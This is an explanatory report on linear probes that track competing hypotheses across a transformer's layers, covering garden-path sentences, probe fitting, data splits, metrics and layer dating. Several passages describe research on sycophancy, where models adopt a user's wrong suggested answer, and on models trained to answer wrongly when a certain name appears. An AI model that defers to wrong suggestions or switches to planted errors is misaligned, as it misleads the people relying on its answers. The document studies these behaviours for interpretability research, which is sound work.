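# Linear probes for tracking competing hypotheses across a transformer's layers

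## What it means for a layer to hold competing hypotheses

A transformer is the type of neural network used in ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models. It predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a noun is a subject or an object, from the numbers inside the network at one layer. Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared these probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

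Probes at every layer let us follow an answer as it forms and look for rivals that the output alone doesn't show. A model may output a wrong answer even though the right one was present halfway up the network, or reach the right answer after an alternative was ahead until quite late. Such rivals are usually called "competing hypotheses", meaning two or more incompatible values for something the model must settle, such as two parses of a sentence, two answers to a question or two chess moves. The term describes what a probe can find in a vector, not a process of deliberation, and it covers several different findings.

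### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. If $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, the layer does this:

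$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

Attention moves information between positions. Without it, the vector at "bill" in "signed the bill" could contain nothing about "signed". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time, after attention has added its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say it usually transforms features and retrieves facts. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which matters little here. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

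In a model that predicts text from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at a token cannot depend on later ones.

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers wrote. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it and writing back its negative.

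The same arithmetic explains how one vector can carry two incompatible answers. Suppose that a direction $u$ marks one reading of a sentence, a direction $v$ marks the other, and $r$ is everything else in the activation:

$$x = a\,u + b\,v + r$$

If $u$, $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal in the sum $au + bv + r$, a probe along $u$ recovers $a$ and a probe along $v$ recovers $b$. The architecture doesn't make $a$ fall when $b$ rises. In real models the directions may not be orthogonal, and a reading may well occupy many of them, but the sum never forces the model to choose between readings. The model has to choose only when it emits a token, and even then the softmax gives the other candidates some probability.

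### A sentence with two readings

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", which can be read in two ways. "The bill" may be the object of "signed", or "signed" may have no object and "the bill" may be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was on its way to the printers". Most readers assume it is the object and stumble at "was". Linguists call this a garden path sentence.

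The next word may resolve the ambiguity. A comma points to the object reading and "was" to the subject reading, while "of" would leave both possible. A writer can also remove the ambiguity earlier. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) does this with a comma after the first verb, which marks the end of the clause. Hanna and Mueller instead change the verb to "rejected", which requires an object, or "arrived", which cannot take one.

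Neither reading of "bill" is a mistake at that word, because the text so far does not determine which is meant. A question about the capital of Illinois is different, because Chicago competes with Springfield but is wrong from the start. Both are cases of competing hypotheses, but only in the second kind can a model lose a correct answer or discard a wrong one.

### Three claims behind one phrase

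"The layer holds both readings" can mean that both readings are decodable from the same activation. A property is decodable if a specified kind of probe can predict it from activations on examples not used to train the probe. For the politician's bill, this requires one detector for objects and another for subjects, and both must respond at "bill". A single probe that divides its output between the two readings is not enough, because an even split could mean that both are present or that neither is. Hanna and Mueller use a criterion close to the two-detector one. They count a model as considering several readings if internal features for more than one of them are active on the same input, which is what they found in their garden path experiments.

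A stronger claim is that the model gives each reading a graded weight. Probability theory supplies the obvious form for this. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, write the probability of the next word $w$ as an average over the possible parses $s$ of the text so far, with each parse counting in proportion to its own probability:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, \text{text})\; P(s \mid \text{text})$$

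Suppose the object reading has weight 0.9 and the subject reading 0.1, and "was" has probability 0.2 under the subject reading and almost none under the object reading. Then "was" has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, whereas a system that kept only the likelier parse would give it almost no probability. Timkey and colleagues could vary the number of parses kept at each word, from one to a thousand, because their language model builds explicit parses. An ordinary transformer has no explicit list of parses to inspect.

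A model's behaviour gives a rough idea of how much weight it gives each reading. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) reports that when GPT-2 continues sentences of the politician's type, about 3% of its completions on average follow the subject reading. With so uneven a split, the two readings may not be competing at all. As Hanna and Mueller note, a model may give some probability to both continuations without explicitly representing both alternatives. A model that only tracked which words tend to follow "the bill" would also give "was" a little probability.

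Graded weights are easier to find inside a model when we know what they should be. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used a task in which a model recommends flights to a user whose tastes it must infer from earlier choices. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each possible taste should get after each choice. They trained linear probes to output a distribution over tastes and compared it with the ideal one. In a version of Gemma-2 9B trained on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations, the two matched well in the middle layers, starting around layer 15 of 42. The model showed no such match before this training. For the politician's bill, we have no correct weights to compare against, so a probe output of 0.7 for the object reading may reflect the model's weighting or the probe's imperfect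 fit.

Another claim is that one hypothesis leads in early or middle layers and another wins later. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for this in questions about capital cities, including 42 where the wrong candidate was the largest city, like Chicago for Illinois. They used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe because it passes a middle layer's activation directly through the model's own final output map, skipping the remaining layers. At each layer, they subtracted the log probability of the wrong city from that of the right one. On those 42 questions, the difference for OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, was negative in the intermediate layers and positive at the end. The small GPT-2 favoured the largest city throughout, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. OLMo and Llama both favoured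 the capital at the end, so their final answers alone would not show that they differed in earlier layers.

The logit lens can give misleading results for middle layers because their activations may not be in the format that the output map requires. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis where possible with a variant that learns a correction for each layer, and found qualitatively similar results.

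Each of these claims needs its own test, because one can be true without the others. Both readings may be decodable at every layer while the same one leads throughout. The lead may also change without both being decodable at any single layer, if one hypothesis fades before the other appears. Weights of 97 and 3 are graded, but they don't show two closely matched hypotheses.

### Change across layers and change across words

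Support for a hypothesis can change from layer to layer or as the text grows. Suppose the text so far is "After the politician signed the bill". At "bill", each successive layer adds computation but no new text. If the next word is "was", it adds new evidence, and any rational reader would shift towards reading "the bill" as the subject of "was". The activations at "bill" do not change when "was" arrives, because attention only reaches backwards, so any revision has to show up at "was" or later.

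Much of the work on "belief states" concerns the growing text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a probability for each hidden state, written as a row vector $\eta$, and updates it after each token $x$:

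$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover these probabilities from the residual stream.

In one of their illustrations, a process repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the phase and sees "0, 1" can be certain that a random bit comes next, because if the 0 had been the random bit, another 0 would have followed. For an observer who sees "1, 0" instead, either the 0 was the fixed one and a 1 must follow, or it was the random bit and a 0 must follow. Both observers predict 0 and 1 with equal probability, even though the first holds one hypothesis about the phase and the second holds two.

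A transformer can represent such distinctions in earlier layers and lose them by the final layer. Shai and colleagues studied a more complicated process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. They could recover the belief states from all layers together, but not from the final layer alone.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) repeated the experiment with text closer to ordinary language. A larger model wrote the training text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its wording. The variable usually stayed in one state for about 20 tokens, then moved to a neighbouring state. A 12-layer transformer learned from this text alone. At the best layer, a linear readout explained about half the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities ($R^2 = 0.49$). But the score was still 0.41 for a control model trained on text in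 which the variable could jump to any other state, so most of the score reflects recognition of the states rather than knowledge of how one leads to the next.

Jerpelea also warns that, just after a switch, an activation may still contain traces of the previous state. Similarly, a second hypothesis that a probe finds at one token in a sentence may be left over from earlier words and no longer competing at that token. From here on, this report focuses on change across layers at one token, with the text held fixed, and those comparisons need to account for such leftovers.

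### Decodable and used

The model could still ignore what the probe finds. It uses a hypothesis only if that hypothesis has a causal effect on the output, and showing this requires an intervention in which researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes too. Probing alone cannot show this because, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't take the model's own task into account. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Such information can persist because the residual stream keeps everything until something deletes it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that even a high score shows that information is available without showing how much it shapes the representation.

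Some philosophers want the definition of "represent" to include use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a given task, and objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. That loss of generality seems acceptable in the study of overrides, where the question is always about a particular output. But it is simpler not to redefine "represent" and to say "decodable" or "used" as the evidence allows.

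In the flight recommendation task, the user's taste could be decoded from layers where changing it did not reliably affect the recommendation. When Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the middle layers to represent a different taste, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations tended to change to match. The same change in the upper layers had no reliable effect, although probes could still decode the taste there. A second model, trained on the users' true choices instead, agreed with the ideal recommendation 69% of the time. When the researchers decoded the tastes from that model's activations and used a formula to compute the recommendation, agreement rose to 78%. The model therefore gave some wrong answers even though its activations contained enough information for a right one. The information may never have reached the recommendation, so these errors need not be overrides, in which the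 model first favors a right answer and then switches to a wrong one.

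## Training a probe for each hypothesis at every layer

According to Belinkov, the first probing studies were probably two from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from fixed word vectors. In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network to predict the same classes as the network. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of the validation photographs, and a probe after the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The error fell almost steadily in between, so the classes became more linearly separable with depth, meaning that flat boundaries divided them better.

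A later layer of such a network cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, because it has no other input. The improvement comes from each layer putting the information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. In a transformer, a rising probe score could mean that a layer rearranged information already at that token position, or that attention brought information in from another position.

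A probe's score does not always rise with depth. Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes the last layer to separate the classes the network must output. There is no such pressure to make a losing hypothesis decodable. Even for the winning answer, the pattern across layers differs between models. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) probed 12-layer transformers that had to name, for example, the tallest of several people. In a model trained to answer immediately, the answer became decodable in the middle layers and probe accuracy peaked near the output, whereas accuracy was high at every depth in a model trained to write out its reasoning first.

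Probes are useful for studying competing hypotheses because they can be trained on labels other than the network's own output classes. For example, a prompt might start with "I think the answer is B" and continue with a four-option question whose correct answer is C. B and C are the competing hypotheses, and we want one probe for the correct answer and another for the suggested answer at every layer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used prompts like this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's wrong suggestion. They looked only at the model's outputs, but much of their design carries over to probes.

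### Collecting the activations

The first step is to choose a token position that comes after all the text the hypotheses depend on. In these prompts, the obvious choice is the end of "Answer:", because the next token is the model's answer.

Probing only the last tokens, which introduce the answer, can make the winning option seem to emerge later than it does. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, probed Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option science questions. Probes could decode the winning option in the middle layers at the line break right after the last option, but decoding at the tokens that introduce the answer stayed weak until later layers.

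Next, the researcher runs the model on every prompt and saves the vector at the chosen position after each layer. One pass per prompt is enough because the model's weights never change. Reusing the saved vectors is much faster than rerunning the model. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 samples a second when they ran ResNet-50 and about 6,000 a second when they used saved activations.

Bookkeeping errors are easy to make at this stage. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, notes that in a widely used software library's list of hidden states, entry 0 is the token vector before any layer, and the last entry has already passed through the model's final normalisation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average vector norm drops from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, so the last two entries are not on the same scale. Yen also warns that accidentally duplicating the start-of-text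 token can change a study's conclusions.

### Assigning labels and splitting the data

Each prompt gets one label per hypothesis, here the correct letter and the suggested letter. The labels should come from the question and the prompt, not from the model's answer. A probe trained to predict the model's answer will tend to track whichever hypothesis that answer matches, so it won't help detect the other one.

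The researcher trains the probe on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If versions of the same question land in both parts, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping each group of related examples in one part. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman", and it keeps both members of a pair, and all sentences built from the same template, in the same part. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and holds out a whole type of scenario at a time, such as every story set in a company.

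Leakage between the training and test data can raise a probe's score, lower it or barely change it. Yen trained probes to tell whether a passage conflicts with what a model has memorised, using examples that each came in two nearly identical versions, one conflicting and one not. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other, with the opposite label, in the test data. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 56% when Yen kept the two versions together. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares grouped and ungrouped splits for probes that detect corrupted problem-solving traces in five models, and the scores agree to within 0.003. The only way to find out whether leakage affects a particular result is to run the grouped split.

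### Fitting the probe

For a yes/no label $y$ and an activation $x$ at one layer, the standard probe is a logistic regression:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

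$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. If the true label is 1, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The last term is the L2 penalty, which increases with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global minimum. Alain and Bengio cite the lack of convexity as a drawback of probes with several layers.

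There is no standard value for $\lambda$. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 0.001 for every layer. Wong and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation. They split the training data into ten parts, again grouped by question, and tested each candidate value on each part in turn. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the activations, which changes from layer to layer, so it makes sense to rescale each layer's activations first or to choose $\lambda$ separately for each layer.

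The usual reason for a penalty is overfitting, since activations often have thousands of dimensions and a probe can fit the training labels by accident. The penalty also changes which directions the probe uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for linear regression, where the probe predicts a number instead of a class. If we describe the activations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation), the weight on each one is

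$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target and var is its own variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps from noise. Without a penalty their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly silent direction dominates the probe. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$ the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

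Emneby and colleagues saw this in Llama-2-7B when they decoded the birth years of famous people. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out names, while a penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But the problem doesn't always show up in held-out error. In a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the unpenalised probe was more accurate than the penalised one even on held-out data, yet shifting the activations along its directions barely changed the model's output. Their derivation covers only regression probes, and whether logistic probes behave the same way is untested.

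A simpler alternative is the difference in means. The researcher averages the activations with label 1, averages those with label 0, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The score of a new activation is $w \cdot x$, and the midpoint between the two averages can serve as the threshold. The method needs no optimisation or penalty. However, any other difference between the groups, such as topic, also affects $w$, and the method cannot discount directions in which both groups vary a lot. It does well in practice. Mallen and colleagues tested it alongside logistic regression on models that they had trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. They fitted the probes on easy questions that the models answered correctly and tested them on hard questions in the contexts where the models answered wrongly. Logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap between a probe trained on the errors and one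 trained on the truth, and the difference in means recovered 69%.

### Choosing what each probe predicts

With several possible answers, the most familiar choice is a softmax probe, which Alain and Bengio also used. It computes a score $s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A softmax probe over the options is poorly suited to testing whether two hypotheses are both strongly present. Its probabilities must add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls, and they depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores for A, B, C and D are 0, 3, 3 and 0, the probe gives B and C 48% each. If the scores are −3, 0, 0 and −3, it gives the same probabilities, even though the support for B and C is weaker.

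Separate binary probes avoid this because their outputs don't have to add up to one. With one logistic probe per option, scores of 3 for both B and C become 95% each, and scores of 0 become 50% each. However, the labels can reintroduce the competition. If every probe is trained on "is this the correct option?", exactly one label per item is positive, and training pushes the other three outputs down. When a suggestion competes with the truth, it is better to give each hypothesis its own label.

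A regression probe can be trained to predict the weights of all the hypotheses at once if we can calculate what those weights should be. In Jerpelea's experiment with a hidden eight-state variable, the target was the ideal observer's probability for each state. The probe's highest-weighted state was the true one 58% of the time. The ideal observer was right only 76% of the time, because the text often leaves the state uncertain, so the probe's accuracy should be judged against 76% rather than 100%.

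The target can also come from the model's own output. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trains regression probes to predict the logarithm of P(correct)/P(suggested) from activations at the ends of sentences in a model's reasoning. This directly measures which answer is ahead but, like the softmax, cannot distinguish two strong candidates from two weak ones with the same ratio.

A linear probe may score low only because its labels define the hypothesis differently from how the model represents it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining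 it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

### Why two options are not enough

Suppose the question is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the hypotheses are yes and no. The "no" probe uses the same labels as the "yes" probe, with 0 and 1 swapped. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, flipping the sign of $w$ and $b$ turns the best "yes" probe into the best "no" probe, so the two have the same accuracy at every layer. Plotting them as two curves would be misleading, because there is only one variable, and the probability of "no" rises by definition when the probability of "yes" falls.

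Mallen and colleagues' study shows both the value and a limit of using a second set of labels. The researchers trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be decoding either the truth or the model's upcoming output, because the two coincide there. To separate them, the researchers scored the probe on Bob's prompts, using only conflict items, the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. A score of 1 means that the probe always matches Alice's answer, and 0 means that it always matches Bob's. But since every answer is true or false, a score in the middle cannot show whether the activation contains both answers or neither.

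Hypotheses that usually agree are almost impossible to tell apart without conflict items. If the user's suggestion is right in 90% of the prompts, a probe that decodes only the correct answer will score 90% as a "suggestion" probe, but zero on the conflict items, where the suggestion is wrong.

If we use only conflict items, the suggested answer is never correct, so each label carries information about the other. With two options, each label fully determines the other. We can avoid this by crossing the labels independently, so that each possible correct answer occurs equally often with each possible suggestion. Four letters give 16 combinations, four of which have a correct suggestion. The probes are trained on all 16 and tested on the conflict items. Crossing helps even with two options, because the truth and the suggestion then agree on half the items and no single direction can decode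 both. A third option also lets us check, when support for C falls, whether it went to the suggested answer or to an option that nobody mentioned.

Yao and colleagues used nearly this design. For each question, they drew one wrong option at random and suggested either that option or the correct one. They rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. They also included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", which mentions a letter without endorsing it. A probe study needs this control too, because a "suggested answer" probe may otherwise detect only that the prompt contains a B.

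*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly without help, still favours the correct text when the letters or texts are swapped, and favours a wrong option over the correct one when the user suggests it. It then uses the wrong option that shifts the model most. This yields many cases in which the model favours the suggestion over the correct answer. However, the suggested option is probably also the wrong answer that the model already found most plausible, so the two are hard to separate. Choosing the wrong option at random avoids this problem but yields fewer successful suggestions.

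Answer letters and option texts also need to be varied independently. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters while keeping the option texts in order, then applied their probes without retraining. After the last option, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Near the answer, they identified the new letter but not the position. Without the reassignment, the probes at both points would have seemed to track the answer itself.

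### A worked example

Suppose we have 400 four-option questions, and each letter is the correct answer to 100 of them. We write every question four times, with the user suggesting A, B, C and D in turn. This gives 1,600 prompts, in which each of the 16 combinations of correct and suggested letter appears 100 times. We train on all four versions of 300 questions and test on all four versions of the other 100. Of the 400 test prompts, 300 are conflict items.

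At each layer of a 32-layer model, we fit two softmax probes to the activation at the end of "Answer:". One predicts the correct letter and the other predicts the suggested letter. The probes are separate, and each one's probabilities for the four letters sum to 1. Take a question whose correct answer is C and whose suggested answer is B. At layer 20, the correct-answer probe gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.2, 1.0, 3.1 and −0.4, which gives C a probability of 83%. The suggested-answer probe gives them scores of 0, 4.0, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives B a probability of 93%.

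The scores above and the accuracies below are invented for illustration. The accuracies are for the 300 conflict items, on which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Layer | Correct-answer probe | Suggested-answer probe | Items that both probes get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 64% | could be none |
| 12 | 58% | 93% | at least 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 96% | at least 81% |
| 26 | 82% | 97% | at least 79% |
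| 32 | 61% | 98% | at least 59% |

The last column follows from the other two. If one probe fails on 15% of the items and the other on 4%, they can fail on at most 19% between them, so both succeed on at least 81%. The two high averages therefore come largely from the same items, and at layer 20 both answers must be decodable from the same activation in most cases.

The suggested-answer probe scores higher at every layer, but this doesn't mean that the suggestion is the leading hypothesis. The suggested letter appears in the prompt, while the model has to work out the correct one, so the suggestion is easier to decode. Small changes in accuracy between layers may also be noise, because the 300 conflict items come from only 100 questions and the standard error at 85% accuracy could be as large as 3.6 percentage points. Noise could explain the drop from 85% to 82%, but not the drop to 61%.

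### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of items that the probe gets right. It suits the example above because each letter is correct equally often. For a binary probe that judges one option at a time, only a quarter of the labels are positive, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses, averages the accuracies on the two classes, so that probe would get 50%.

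Wong and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. Because AUC pools options from all questions, it can depend on how a probe ranks options from different questions, though choosing an answer only requires comparing options within the same question. So Wong and colleagues also checked how often the highest-scoring of a question's four options was correct.

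Neither score measures whether the probe is calibrated, which it must be for its probabilities to be taken at face value. In a calibrated probe, about 80% of the items given a probability of 80% are positive. A strong penalty tends to worsen calibration by pulling the probabilities towards the average. If a calibrated probe gives C a probability of 70%, C is correct in about 70% of such cases, but the model itself may put much more or much less weight on C.

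Accuracy depends on the probe's decision threshold, but AUC does not. For example, if three positive items score 1, 2 and 3 and three negative items score −1, −2 and −3, a threshold of zero gives 100% accuracy, and AUC is 1. If the same frozen probe is applied in another condition where every score is 4 higher, the positives score 5, 6 and 7 and the negatives 3, 2 and 1, so the probe calls everything positive. Accuracy falls to 50%, as if the information had vanished, but AUC is still 1 because every positive item still scores higher than every negative one. Changing $b$ but not $w$ would restore the accuracy.

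Probes refitted at each layer, like those in the worked example, largely avoid this problem because they get a new threshold each time. Frozen probes are still affected. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found that the accuracy of their frozen probes fell towards zero over the course of a Sudoku puzzle, while AUC stayed near 1.

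## Reading when a hypothesis appears, leads and fades

We have to pick a layer from the probe's accuracy curve to say when the correct answer appeared or faded in the worked example, and the usual methods give different layers.

### Dating a hypothesis from its curve

Here is the invented curve for the correct-answer probe, now at every second layer:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
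|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 27 | 29 | 33 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 78 | 82 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 82 | 75 | 67 | 61 |

One option is to take the first layer above a threshold. A 40% threshold gives layer 10, and a 70% threshold, used in *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), gives layer 14. The steepest rise, 17 points, ends at layer 12, and the peak is at layer 20.

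If the threshold is "significantly above chance", the onset layer depends on the number of test questions. With 100 questions, a score has to reach about 34% to be significant, which happens at layer 10. With 10,000 questions, 26% is enough, and the same curve has its onset at layer 4.

The layer at which a signal first appears also depends on the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes probes that detect prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model's response derails. Their balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.83–0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. At every layer from 4 onward, they beat probes trained on shuffled labels. But a probe on a much smaller model, which had not written the responses, reached 0.72, because the prompts that lead to derailed responses are more ambiguous. If the signal must also beat that baseline, its onset could be as late as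 layer 20.

Peaks are hard to locate because many curves flatten out. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUC for each concept in each of three models varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth onward. The confidence interval at the best layer always overlapped the one at a fixed layer about 44% of the way through the model. The invented curve has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so a new sample of questions could easily move its peak to layer 18 or 24.

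An average over layers is less sensitive to a single noisy score. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the "expected layer", which weights each layer by how much the score $S$ improved there:

$$E = \frac{\sum_l l\,\big(S(l)-S(l-1)\big)}{\sum_l \big(S(l)-S(l-1)\big)}$$

The invented curve has an expected layer of 13 if we count only the layers up to its peak. If we include the decline, the expected layer falls to 1.6, where the probe would be close to guessing, because the drops in score in late layers enter as large negative terms. *Derivational Probing* largely avoids this by training each probe on a weighted average of all layers so far, which keeps the scores from falling but also makes the method unsuitable for detecting a hypothesis that fades. To find where a hypothesis fades, we can use the last layer with a score above a threshold or the layer where the score falls most steeply. For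 the invented curve, these are layer 28 (with a 70% threshold) and layer 30.

The layers at which a hypothesis seems to appear, lead and fade also depend on the test set. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that probes for question difficulty peak at earlier layers when tested across languages than within one language. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. At layer 4, the probes may therefore be detecting something that correlates with truth in simple statements, but not yet truth itself.

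### Information that later layers only carry forward

Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, high accuracy at layer 20 may mean only that layer 12 wrote the answer and the next eight layers left it alone. A frozen probe can help to separate the two cases. If $w$ is its direction, the score after a layer is the old score plus what the layer wrote along $w$:

$$w \cdot x_{l+1} = w \cdot x_l + w \cdot \text{attention} + w \cdot \text{MLP}$$

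Suppose layer 12 adds 2 to the score and layers 13 to 20 add almost nothing. Probes will do well at all nine layers, but only layer 12 wrote the answer along this direction. A refit probe has a different $w$ at each layer, so its scores can't be split into a contribution from each layer.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the most accurate layer may only be retaining a concept. The paper instead uses the "belief layer", where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply, and requires accuracy there to be close to its peak. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the belief layer is 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

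Their objection to using the most accurate layer is sound, but the evidence for the belief layer is weak. The rule uses only the scores of positive examples. If their average score rises from 10 to 30 while that of the negative examples rises from 5 to 25, the layer separates the classes no better than before, yet it could still qualify as the belief layer. The rule's choice of layer 22 for toxicity is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Probes could decode toxicity from early layers, and two first-layer features that respond to slurs and expletives accounted for much of the probe's score, so layer 22 may have amplified a signal that was already present. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rule places truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe was right only 55.2% of the time on balanced classes.

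Palit and colleagues tested some of the features behind the score. When they removed features that fed the toxicity probe but not the next-token prediction, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the most likely next token never changed, so these features produce much of the score. But they ran this test only at the belief layers, so it can't show that those layers correctly mark the belief's timing.

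Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes dating a concept by a range of layers. The starting point is the distance between the two classes' average activations, divided by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0\right)}}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is a class's total variance. A shift that both classes share cancels out, and so does uniform growth in the size of the activations. In the simplest version, the zone begins where $S$ rises at more than half its maximum rate for at least two layers and ends where it falls for two layers in a row. Many curves had several peaks, so Henry's main method splits them at the low points between peaks. Across 35 models and seven concepts, this gave an average of 2.2 zones per concept. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order had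 peaks at layers 4 and 12. The directions at a concept's shallow and deep peaks were quite different, with average cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.41, so giving a single layer for when a concept appears may merge two signals.

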